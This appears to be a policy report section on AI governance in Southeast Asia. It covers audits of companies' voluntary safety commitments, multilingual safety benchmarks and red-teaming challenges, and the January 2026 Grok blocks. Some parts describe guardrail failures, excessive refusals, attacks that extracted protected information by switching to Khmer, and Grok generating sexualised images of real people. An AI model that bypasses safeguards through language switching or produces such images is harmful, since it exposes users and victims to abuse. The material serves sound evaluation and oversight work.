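The case studies in the ASEAN Guide give more detail than any survey, but they cannot show that companies followed the Guide, because the practices predate it. They also mostly concern systems that could do limited harm. In one, the Indonesian app company Gojek uses a model that allocates discount promotions to raise customers' spending within a budget. Gojek sensibly has its data scientists build the model and its campaign managers report problems, and both groups watch how it performs.

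The section on communicating with stakeholders describes how Gojek's customers give "implicit feedback" by responding to promotions, which the company's staff then read in the model's performance figures. That may be enough for coupons, but it would be useless for refused loans, because there is no data on whether a trader who was turned down would have repaid.

EY, the consultancy behind the survey of executives, supplied another case. It rates its models as high, medium or low risk and monitors them accordingly, but much of its account describes a platform and framework it also promotes to clients. UCARE.AI, the hospital billing firm, describes its checks more fully. Two data scientists develop competing models for the same problem, medical advisers review the outputs, and the hospital runs a blind test before approving the model. Other hospitals could copy this procedure, but the case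 is weak evidence of the Guide's effect.

Accenture's case in the Expanded Guide is equally weak evidence. Following up on existing cases would be more valuable than adding new ones. ASEAN could ask Gojek or the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz which practices they have added or dropped since February 2024, and whether any review ever stopped a launch.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

Outside Southeast Asia, researchers have compared specific promises with what named companies did. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models with red teaming, protect them from theft and report their limitations.

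Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, audited them as follows:

1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws.
2. They gathered what each company had published by 31 December 2024.
3. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all, and the whole team settled disagreements.

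The companies scored 53% on average, from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government. The average score was 17% for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, and 11 companies scored zero. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but three companies disclosed two of the three measures.

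These scores are less reliable than they look. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of decisions, compared with about half if they had scored at random. They blamed much of the disagreement on vague commitments such as "protecting children". Eight companies also received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, although they made no models that produce either. Those marks account for about an eighth of all the points. Scores could also be too low, because a company that kept a promise without publishing any evidence scored zero on it.

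The audit also has no baseline. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices suited the commitments. If so, OpenAI's high score is evidence that it does much of what it promised, but not that the promise changed its behavior.

### The Seoul commitments and the safety index

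At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Each company was to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain what it would do if a model approached that level. Publication is easy to verify. Only four companies had published a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). More than a year later, eight of the 20 signatories still had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

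*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria taken partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, it found that many commitments are too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company has kept them. A reviewer could grade these commitments as written, but the result could depend heavily on interpretation, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which also describes turning them into specific checkpoints. A commitment to "adequate testing", for instance, could become a requirement for a dated report that a named manager signs before launch, which a reviewer can ask to see.

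A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine developers for the index on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of the experts share its concerns, as Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades also depend partly on a questionnaire that four of the nine companies did not return.

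No official list shows which developers sell in each ASEAN country, but products from most of the companies in these audits are available in at least part of the region.

| Developer | White House audit, end of 2024 | Safety index, July 2026 | Product available in Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2nd (C) | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | 80% | 1st (C+) | Claude |
| Google | 77% | 3rd (C) | Gemini |
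| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded | Copilot |
| Meta | 67% | 4th | Meta AI, in apps such as WhatsApp |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | 5th or 6th | Qwen |
| xAI | Did not sign | 7th (F) | Grok |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | 8th (F) | DeepSeek chatbot |
| Mistral | Did not sign | 9th (F) | Downloadable models |

A Malaysian bank choosing a model could use the table to decide which supplier to question most closely, but not to predict how a chatbot will treat its customers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the index scores "are not certifications" of how safely models perform in use. Of the index's six subjects, current harms is the closest to deployed model safety, and its grades ranged from B− to F. Mistral objects that the method penalises open models, whose safety controls depend on the businesses that deploy them. The objection has some merit, but that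 dependence also leaves more of the safety work to local deployers with few engineers.

### How often soft law comes with enforcement

Weak follow-through on voluntary AI rules is an old problem. Researchers at Arizona State University collected 634 AI soft-law programmes that governments, companies and other bodies published between 2001 and 2019. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, an article by two of the researchers, reports that about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

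Even the 30% figure is generous, because the researchers counted committees, indicators and internal procedures as enforcement mechanisms. The ASEAN Guide might well qualify by that standard, since it recommends an ethics board and supplies a risk assessment form. The share of documents with a real penalty must be smaller. The figure is also dated, because the collection ends before ChatGPT and before every ASEAN text on AI. It is still useful as a base rate, since most AI soft law documents from that period contained no means of getting anyone to follow them.

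*Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (Gutierrez, 2021) identifies reliance on aligned incentives as the most cited weakness of soft law. An organisation will set up the processes needed to comply only if it believes that compliance serves its own interests. Outsiders can supply that incentive. According to Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, leading journals require stem cell researchers to follow agreed standards before publishing their work. The standards are voluntary, but scientists who ignore them give up a career in the field.

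### When companies follow voluntary rules

The studies use different methods but reach similar conclusions about when companies follow voluntary rules. Companies most readily do things that outsiders can see and that require little of them, such as publishing a strategy or describing a model's capabilities. It is also easier to check whether a company has met a specific duty than a general one. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend commitments that name a goal, fit the company's role in the supply chain and state what evidence would count as success. The ASEAN Guide fits duties to roles fairly well, since it separates developers from deployers, but its "appropriate" level of human control neither names a goal nor states what evidence would show that a company had met it.

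Pressure from someone with power over the company or person also seems to matter, such as a journal for a scientist or the supervisor for a Singaporean bank. An earlier analysis of 1,000 companies found those in Europe, the Middle East and Africa ahead on AI governance, which Thomson Reuters attributes to regulatory pressure. This is the least certain of the conditions, because heavily regulated companies are often also large and rich. Mistral is also a counterexample, since it is based in the EU but came last in the safety index. Peer pressure may play a part, as the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places in the White House audit. But they are also among the companies with the most money to spend on safety.

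Outside banking, most Southeast Asian deployers face little of this pressure on AI. *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed policies up to March 2025 and found implementation uneven and largely voluntary, with few enforceable safeguards. It is reasonable to expect hospitals and retailers in the region to adopt the visible parts of the ASEAN Guide first and postpone bias tests and record-keeping, but nobody has checked whether they do.

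The White House and Seoul audits were possible because named companies had made dated promises. The ASEAN Guide has no signatories, so compliance with it is harder to check. ASEAN could invite banks, hospitals and software firms to commit publicly to three or four specific recommendations, such as keeping a register of AI systems and testing for bias before each launch. An auditor could then ask a sample of them for their registers and test reports, including reports from before they signed. The earlier reports would provide the baseline that the White House audit lacks, and the auditor could check whether a bank that claims to test its lending software has done so.

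## Safety tests of models in Southeast Asian languages

Most published tests find AI systems less safe in Southeast Asian languages than in English. The gap looks small when the best chat models answer translated questions, but it is large for some of the filters that companies put around them. Among the languages with good data, results are worst in Burmese. There is almost no data for Khmer. These tests measure how systems behave, which is the third of the four steps from rule to safety, but they were not designed to show whether a rule had changed that behaviour.

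### How a safety test works

A tester first collects harmful requests, such as one for help with tax evasion, and harmless requests that may look alarming, such as a student's question about how tax inspectors detect evasion. The tester sends them all to the system and judges each answer by a written rule. For example, an answer might fail if it helps with the crime, even if it opens with a warning. A second language model often judges the answers and people check its work, as in Singapore's assurance pilot.

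The results include the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer and the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Either rate can mislead on its own.

Suppose a tester sends 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests in Vietnamese to two bank chatbots. Chatbot A gives 40 unsafe answers (8%) and 25 needless refusals (5%). Chatbot B gives 10 unsafe answers (2%) and 200 needless refusals (40%). If the bank receives 10,000 messages a day and 100 of them are harmful, A gives 8 unsafe answers a day and B gives 2. But B also refuses 3,960 harmless messages a day, compared with 495 for A. A bank might accept that many refusals for questions about large transfers, but is unlikely to accept them for questions about opening hours.

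A guardrail model is a separate model that screens users' messages to a chatbot, the chatbot's answers before they are sent, or both, and flags text it classifies as harmful. Its two error rates are the share of harmful text it misses and the share of harmless text it flags. Guardrails matter in Southeast Asia because a local bank can add one to a foreign model without the developer's help.

### Guardrails in seven languages

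Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures by language in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. They took 600 requests (349 harmful and 251 harmless) from three English benchmarks, machine-translated them into seven regional languages and had native speakers correct the translations.

The table shows two of the guardrails the researchers tested. Llama Guard 3 is a purpose-built filter from Meta, and Gemma 3 is a general model from Google that they instructed to act as a filter. The shares of missed harm are calculated from the published false-alarm rates and F1 scores, which reflect both missed harm and false alarms.

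| Language | Llama Guard 3: harmful requests missed | Llama Guard 3: harmless requests flagged | Gemma 3: harmful requests missed | Gemma 3: harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 12% | 3% | 44% |
| Vietnamese | 26% | 12% | 3% | 52% |
| Indonesian | 27% | 12% | 4% | 54% |
| Thai | 29% | 12% | 3% | 51% |
| Filipino (Tagalog) | 29% | 15% | 2% | 51% |
| Malay | 30% | 13% | 4% | 54% |
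| Tamil | 31% | 11% | 4% | 63% |
| Burmese | 43% | 11% | 3% | 71% |

Llama Guard 3 misses twice as many harmful requests in Burmese as in English. Gemma 3 catches nearly all harmful requests in every language, but it also flags most harmless requests in Burmese. Poor performance in Burmese would therefore expose a company's users to harm if it used Llama Guard 3, and drive customers away if it used Gemma 3. Part of Llama Guard 3's problem is its default threshold for flagging a request, which is much higher than the one at which it performed best. A company with Burmese test data could choose a better threshold itself.

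Safety also depends on how a company handles flagged requests. When Llama Guard 3 blocked flagged requests to a Llama chat model, the share of safe answers rose from 85% to 95%, but the share of all requests that got a real answer fell from 82% to 62%. When flagged requests were instead passed to the chat model with a warning, 91% of answers were safe and 69% of requests got a real answer. The fall in real answers overstates the effect on honest users, because some of the lost answers were to harmful requests.

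Commercial safety filters can perform far worse in some of the region's languages than in others. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, a benchmark of 1,341 texts in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Two of the three lead authors work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Amazon's filter had an F1 score of 66.5 out of 100 in Singlish, 18.5 in Malay and 0.6 in Tamil. It caught almost nothing in Tamil, so a company that relied on it for Tamil-speaking customers would have had practically no filter.

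High scores on RabakBench are harder to interpret. About 77% of its texts are unsafe, so a filter that flagged every text would score about 87. The best of the 13 guardrails tested, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, averaged 82. The benchmark also puts some products at a disadvantage, because the researchers generated about a fifth of the texts by looking for mistakes in five filters, including Amazon's.

### Chat models and the models that judge them

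Tasawong and colleagues also measured how often chat models gave safe answers to the translated requests and to a second set. Native speakers wrote the second set in English and their own language, about local festivals, landmarks, public figures and customs.

| Model | Translated requests: English | Translated requests: regional languages | Local requests: English | Local requests: regional languages |
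|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.9% | 98.4% | 86.7% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.4% | 97.2% | 92.2% | 87.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.8% | 95.2% | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| Llama-SEA-LION v3 70B | 96.3% | 94.2% | 91.3% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.7% | 86.4% | 84.5% | 71.7% |

On translated requests, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost as safe in the regional languages as in English. On local requests they were about five percentage points less safe, and Llama 3.3 was 13 points less safe. A tester who used only translated requests could conclude that the better models had no language problem.

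However, these figures are much less certain than their decimals imply, because other models judged whether the answers were safe. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers to translated requests in all languages. Its scores in the same benchmark imply that it recognises about 73% of harmful answers in English but only 44% in Burmese. It probably marked many unsafe Burmese answers as safe, so the true gap on translated requests may be larger. For local requests, one model judged the English answers and Gemma 3 judged the rest. At least in English, Gemma 3 flags more harmless answers than the other model does, so the gap on local requests may be smaller than reported. The benchmark's figures for how often models responded at all are even less reliable, because they are identical for several different models.

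Human judges would settle much of this. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test with human judges, run by government AI safety bodies from Singapore, Japan, Britain and elsewhere. The test covered ten languages, but Malay was the only one that is also in the table above. The testers sent up to 699 requests per language to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and people in the participating institutes reviewed the answers. On average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

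The joint test is also the best source on kinds of harm:

- **Deliberate attempts to get around safeguards** succeeded most often, especially outside English.
- **Intellectual property** was the area where the safeguards held best in most languages.
- **Privacy** was an exception to the general pattern, because both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the two models tested in Malay sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. They also mixed Malay with similar languages. The automatic judge often accepted harmful answers because they began with a warning. It disagreed with human reviewers on 19% of answers in Japanese but no more than 5% in Malay, so automatic testing may be more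 practical in Malay. However, the published results come from a single run with few reviewers, and both models are now old. The network had already reported on the exercise in February 2025.

### Bias in everyday questions

Singapore's first regional red-teaming challenge, in November and December 2024, tested models for country-specific stereotypes, which translated requests cannot reveal. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists in language and culture from nine Asian countries, five of them in ASEAN, questioned four models in person. The models were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya 23 and SEA-LION, a model that the state-backed programme AI Singapore adapted to the region's languages. More than 300 people took part in a later online round.

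The specialists chose the biases that mattered most in their own countries, such as those about religion in Indonesia and about the divide between north and south in Vietnam. They had to ask ordinary questions and not try to trick the model. One participant asked for a conversation among three Singaporean prisoners, and the model gave the drug offender a Malay name and the drunk an Indian one. About 86% of the confirmed cases of bias appeared after a single question.

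Annotators confirmed bias in 67.2% of the answers that participants flagged in regional languages, compared with 49.2% in English. These are shares of the flagged answers, not of all answers. Staff connected with IMDA judged the English answers, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. IMDA also says that participants' command of each language affected the results. The 18-point difference therefore suggests a weakness outside English but doesn't show how large it is.

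A later test of a product in use found the same kind of bias. KBTG, the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank, put a chatbot that answers employees' questions about insurance and benefits into Singapore's assurance sandbox. According to the case study *Jingjai*, the testing firm Vulcan ran 1,276 tests in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Latin letters. The chatbot handled well-known sensitive subjects competently, including the monarchy and the border dispute with Cambodia, but it was biased against people from rural Thailand compared with people from Bangkok. It also named particular shares when asked in Thai what to buy, although it was meant to explain staff benefits.

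Attacks succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English, and least often in Thai written in Latin letters. Vulcan did not treat this last result as evidence of safety, because the chatbot often hadn't understood the request. The same problem could make a model look safe in any language it handles badly, including Burmese or Khmer. A test should therefore record whether the model understood the request and whether its answer was safe.

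### Khmer: one striking result and very little data

Tasawong and colleagues left out Khmer and Lao because they could not find annotators who passed their qualification test. The best-known result for Khmer comes from Singapore's second red-teaming challenge, held in January 2026 with more than 80 people from 14 countries, including every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste. This time, participants tried to extract protected information from simulated applications.

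IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one participant testing an application needed more than an hour and 58 different approaches in English, but succeeded immediately with the first simple question in Khmer. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports a second case, in which an application revealed a password in Khmer but not in English.

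These examples show that protection can fail completely in Khmer, but not how often it does. IMDA also found that the same application could protect information in one attempt and reveal it in the next, so the result of a single comparison depends partly on chance. The failures are still a reason for a Cambodian hospital to test its chatbot in Khmer before connecting it to patient records. The challenge's partners included the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology and the technology ministry of Laos. Both might be able to recruit the annotators that earlier researchers could not find.

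### Is the gap narrowing?

The evidence is mixed, and no published series of tests repeats the same requests in the same languages from year to year. The next best method is to compare older and newer versions of a model on the same benchmark.

| Comparison | Gap between English and regional languages: older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 to 3.3 (70B), translated requests | 7.3 points | 5.3 points |
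| Llama 3.1 to 3.3 (70B), local requests | 12.3 points | 12.8 points |
| Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 Flash, translated requests | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 Flash, local requests | None: regional languages 3.9 points safer | 5.1 points |

The gap on translated requests shrank slightly in both model families, but the gap on local requests did not. The Gemini result is odd and may be partly due to the use of different judges for different languages.

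Results for guardrails show even more clearly why it is risky to rely on one score. On RabakBench, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 74 in Tamil, up from 47 for Llama Guard 3. But in the benchmark by Tasawong and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 flagged 45% of harmless Tamil requests, up from 11%. It apparently flags far more Tamil text of all kinds, which raises its RabakBench score because most of the texts in that benchmark are unsafe. Qwen3Guard shows more convincing progress. Its score for recognising harmful answers was only 1.5 points lower in the regional languages than in English, compared with 5.3 points for Llama Guard 3.

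All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not apply to the chatbots that people in Bangkok or Jakarta used in late 2026. Newer models may well have closed more of the gap in widely spoken languages such as Vietnamese and Indonesian. They are less likely to have done so for local customs and for languages with little training text.

Developers have started building guardrails for Southeast Asia. *SEALGuard* (2025) adapts a multilingual model into a guardrail for the region's languages, and *SEA-Guard* (2026) presents guardrails that can also check images. The tests in *SEA-Guard* include the benchmark by Tasawong and colleagues and an older one that relied on Google Translate without human checks. Training on regional material seems to help. SEA-LION gave safe answers to 81% of local requests in regional languages, about ten percentage points more than the Llama model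 it is based on. AI Singapore, which develops SEA-LION, also employs several of the researchers who built the benchmark, so an independent repeat of the test would be worthwhile.

### Local norms and the meaning of "safe"

One difficulty with locally written tests is that people in the same country may disagree about what is harmful. Tasawong and colleagues built a third set of requests around things people should not do in each country. Guardrails scored about 36 points lower on this set than on the translated requests, both in English and in the regional languages. The researchers conclude that the models lack knowledge of local norms and taboos.

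The drop is probably real, but its size is misleading. Only 22% of the requests in this set are harmful, compared with 58% of the translated ones, and the scoring method gives lower scores when harmful requests are rare, even to a filter that guesses. The figures for Myanmar rest on just eight harmful requests. Instructing the models to consider the country's norms raised SEA-LION's score in the regional languages by 7.3 points but slightly lowered GPT-4o's, so a company can't count on fixing the problem by telling a foreign model to respect local culture.

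The labels are a more serious concern. To count as safe, a text had to be culturally appropriate given a country's traditions and regulations. Annotators marked as harmful a request for a blog post arguing that it is acceptable to criticise Buddhism in Myanmar, and another that mocked a Bangkok museum as creepy. Both might offend people, but that is different from giving a dangerous medical answer or leaking a bank record. The researchers partly recognised this by adding a "sensitive" category for cases on which annotators disagreed, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family. But existing guardrails can only classify text as safe or harmful, so the researchers had to score the sensitive cases as one or the other.

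A government could use such a benchmark to present censorship as safety, since a chatbot that refused all political questions might score very well on it. Regional benchmarks would be more useful if they reported offence, illegality and injury to people separately. A bank could then check that its chatbot stayed within the law without assuming that it also protected customers.

### What the tests say about governance

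These results show a need for safer systems, but they do not measure the effect of any policy. They also show that the voluntary approach can produce evidence without a statute, such as the finding that a filter barely worked in Tamil. Singapore's regulator ran both red-teaming challenges, the country's AI safety institute led the joint test, and public money paid for much of the benchmark research. ASEAN's Expanded Guide called for regional benchmarks in January 2025, and researchers had built two within a year, though they do not say that the guide prompted the work.

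The reports cited here do not show whether anyone fixed the flaws that these tests found. Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore agreed to let participants test their models in 2024, but IMDA's report on the challenge does not describe any later change to a model. The Thai chatbot is the closest case of a deployer responding. KBTG assigned two specialists to the project for about four weeks, during and after the tests, and drew lessons about testing in several languages. GovInsider calls the result a wake-up call for the bank. But the case study does not mention a fix or a second round of tests, so it's unclear whether the chatbot still names shares to buy.

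Who controls a test also matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) reports that Kenyan staff in the joint exercise judged the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis, but did not choose the models or define the measures. The records show no right to repeat the test. Cambodia or Laos could be in the same position in a programme led by Singapore. If most Cambodians used a chatbot that Singapore had not selected, even a well-run test would not cover it. ASEAN AI Safe could let each member nominate one widely used product and one local harm for every joint test.

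### A study that could detect the effect of a rule

None of the studies above compares the same systems before and after a rule took effect. Singapore's AI guidelines for financial institutions offer a good opportunity, because the expectations take effect in October 2027 and October 2028. Malaysian banks also serve customers in Malay and English, but they are outside the guidelines. A study could work as follows:

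1. **Choose the systems.** Researchers select 15 customer chatbots from banks and insurers in each country.
2. **Write the requests.** Native speakers write 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests in each language, covering matters such as unsuitable investments, fraud and other customers' data. The researchers keep them secret so that nobody can train a model on them.
3. **Test before the deadline.** They send every request several times. Judges who do not know the country or the date mark each answer as safe, unsafe, needlessly refused or not understood.
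4. **Test the underlying models separately.** This shows how much of any improvement comes from the foreign developer and how much from the bank's own instructions and filters.
5. **Repeat after October 2028** with the same requests and a new set of similar ones.

If unsafe answers fell from 12% to 5% in Singapore and from 11% to 8% in Malaysia, Malaysia's three-point decline would be an estimate of the effect of better models and ordinary commercial pressure. The other four points of Singapore's seven-point decline could be the effect of the guidelines, especially if the models had improved equally in both countries. But if needless refusals in Singapore had risen from 5% to 30%, the banks would mostly have made their chatbots less useful.

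The precision of such a study depends more on the number of banks than on the number of requests, because all the answers from one chatbot come from the same model and filters. Some banks operate in both countries and may use one chatbot for both, which would hide part of the effect. Malaysia may also pass its own AI law in the meantime. Singaporean banks have known the draft expectations since November 2025, so some have probably begun to comply. The first round of tests should therefore start well before the deadline.

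Vietnam's AI Law would need a different test because customer-service chatbots are not on its high-risk list, so a change in their answers would reveal little about the law. With lenders' consent, researchers could instead submit matched loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender or home province, before and after the 1 September 2027 deadline. Lenders in Thailand, whose AI bill is still a draft, could be the comparison group. The first round would have to happen by the summer of 2027, because researchers could not reconstruct later how the software treated applicants before the law applied to it.

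## The Grok blocks of January 2026: a case of enforcement

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. None of the three has an AI statute, so their authorities used older laws on online content and crime. They restored access within about three weeks in return for promises. The blocks were faster than the response in Britain and the European Union, which opened formal investigations that were still undecided in the autumn. But the blocks did not clearly make the product safe, because journalists found Grok producing such images even after access returned.

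### How the images spread

Grok has its own website and app, and xAI also built it into Musk's social network X. On X, a user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Isolated cases came to light in May 2025, and by late December the practice had become widespread.

An analysis reported by Bloomberg estimated that Grok made 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour on 5 and 6 January, or about 160,000 a day. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. That count depends on judgements about how old a person looks, but even a large error would leave many children among the victims.

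On 8 January xAI said it was limiting image generation and editing to paying subscribers, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Other users could still alter pictures with X's editing button or in Grok's own app.

### Three countries, three legal bases

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs blocked Grok on 10 January, before any other government did. The minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity, according to the state news agency ANTARA. VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI* reports that the ministry relied on its rules for electronic system operators.

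Before restricting access to Grok, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards, TechNode Global reports. It cited Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which prohibits obscene and grossly offensive content online. X's safeguards depended largely on users reporting images after Grok had made them, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. MCMC considered this insufficient and restricted access on 11 January until effective safeguards were in place, Bernama (2026) reports. Two days later the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said that the restriction did not cover the rest of X and that legal action was possible.

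The Philippine Department of Information and Communications Technology announced its block on 15 January and imposed it the next day. It cited several laws, including the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009, according to Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures*. The telecommunications regulator then told internet providers to cut off access to Grok. The block went ahead even though X had announced on 14 January that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people on X to show them in revealing clothing.

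| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Rules for electronic system operators | Communications and Multimedia Act, Section 233 | Child pornography and cybercrime laws |
| Blocked | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Access restored | 1 February | 23 January | 21 January |
| Length of block | 22 days | 12 days | 5 days |
| What the company offered | Written commitment to specific measures | Confirmation that safeguards were in place | Removal of image manipulation tools |

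### The terms on which access returned

The Philippine cybercrime centre said Grok's developer had promised that the platform would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (2026) says the change applies only to the local market. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that the government lifted the block after a technical assessment by several agencies. This suggests that officials did more than accept the promise, but they do not appear to have published what they tested.

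Wong's *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures* (2026) reports that MCMC met X on 21 January and lifted the Malaysian restriction two days later. According to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*, MCMC referred in its statement to the company's "initial confirmations" and promised continued monitoring. On this account, Malaysia relied mostly on X's assurances.

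Indonesia kept its block in place longest and got the most detailed terms. X Corp submitted a written commitment covering stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and procedures for responding to incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). Alexander Sabar, a senior ministry official, said the commitment was a basis for evaluation and that monitoring would continue, according to MARKETECH APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026). An outsider would need the text of the commitment, and preferably the ministry's later evaluations, to check whether X kept it.

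### No sign of coordination through ASEAN

The authorities justified the blocks under national law, and no ASEAN guide or body appears to have played a part. Yet the Expanded Guide had listed deepfakes among its six risks a year earlier, ASEAN's leaders had announced ASEAN AI Safe less than three months before the blocks, and the Philippines held ASEAN's chair at the time.

The dates suggest the governments copied one another more than they coordinated, though officials may have talked in private. Malaysia followed Indonesia within a day, but the Philippines waited most of another week, and each country settled its own terms. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes all three restrictions as "conditional and corrective", meaning access would return once the companies complied with domestic law and improved their safeguards.

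Joint terms would have given the three governments more bargaining power. For example, ASEAN AI Safe could have written one set of test requests in Indonesian, Malay and Filipino, and each government could have restored access only after Grok refused them. The network was probably too new to do this in January 2026, so the next such case would be a fairer test of its usefulness.

### What a block can and cannot reach

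A regulator usually blocks a service by ordering internet providers to stop connecting customers to its web addresses. The company that runs the service does not have to cooperate, so blocking is useful against a foreign company that ignores the regulator's letters. But it also cuts off people who use the chatbot for translation or coding. Determined users can get around the block with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country.

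Grok was harder to block because it is built into X. Internet providers can cut off Grok's own website and app, but Grok also replies to users on X, which Malaysia left open. Unless X switched Grok off for Malaysians, the restriction may not have reached X, where much of the public abuse happened.

National blocks also restrain local users more than they protect victims. If a woman in Surabaya has a public photograph on X, a stranger in Sydney can still ask Grok to undress her, and the result can circulate worldwide. The blocks were therefore more valuable as pressure on the company than as protection for victims. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) argues that governments have become less tolerant of companies that release a product first and fix it later.

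### What Grok did after the promises

On 14 January X also announced that it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. But verified users of X and users of the separate Grok app could still make them. On 26 January, three days after Malaysia restored access and five days after the Philippines did, CBS News reported that Grok still let people digitally undress others without consent. In March xAI limited the image tool on its own site and app to paying subscribers, so fewer people could misuse it, but the capability remained. In June Wired found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still hosted on Grok.

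Reuters also tested Grok and got sexualised images even after telling it that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article does not give a date for the test.

The company evidently changed its product, but the changes were incomplete. They may have worked better in the three countries than elsewhere, since X promised restrictions by location and the Philippine deal may have covered only the local market. Nobody appears to have published a test from Jakarta, Kuala Lumpur or Manila that would show whether they did. A researcher could have sent the same 50 requests every week from accounts in those cities and in Singapore, starting before the blocks. Without such tests, the third step from rule to safety is only partly documented. The fourth is undocumented, because nobody has published a count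 of victims in the three countries before and after the blocks.

### The same weeks elsewhere

| Jurisdiction | First formal steps | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Questions to X on 5 January, investigation on 12 January | No provisional finding by 14 October |
| Japan | Request for improvements on 9 January | No reply from X a week later |
| California | Investigation by the attorney general on 14 January | No known penalty |
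| European Union | Formal investigation on 26 January | Undecided on 3 December |

Japan came closest to using soft law alone. Officials summoned X's Japanese subsidiary, gave it written questions and raised the possibility of guidance under the AI Promotion Act, which carries no penalties. A week later the responsible minister, Kimi Onoda, said X had not replied.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, gave X until 9 January to explain itself, and X met the deadline, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Companies must by law answer Ofcom's formal requests for information or face fines. The contrast with Japan is small but revealing, although the British prime minister had also raised the possibility of banning X, which may have influenced X more than the law did.

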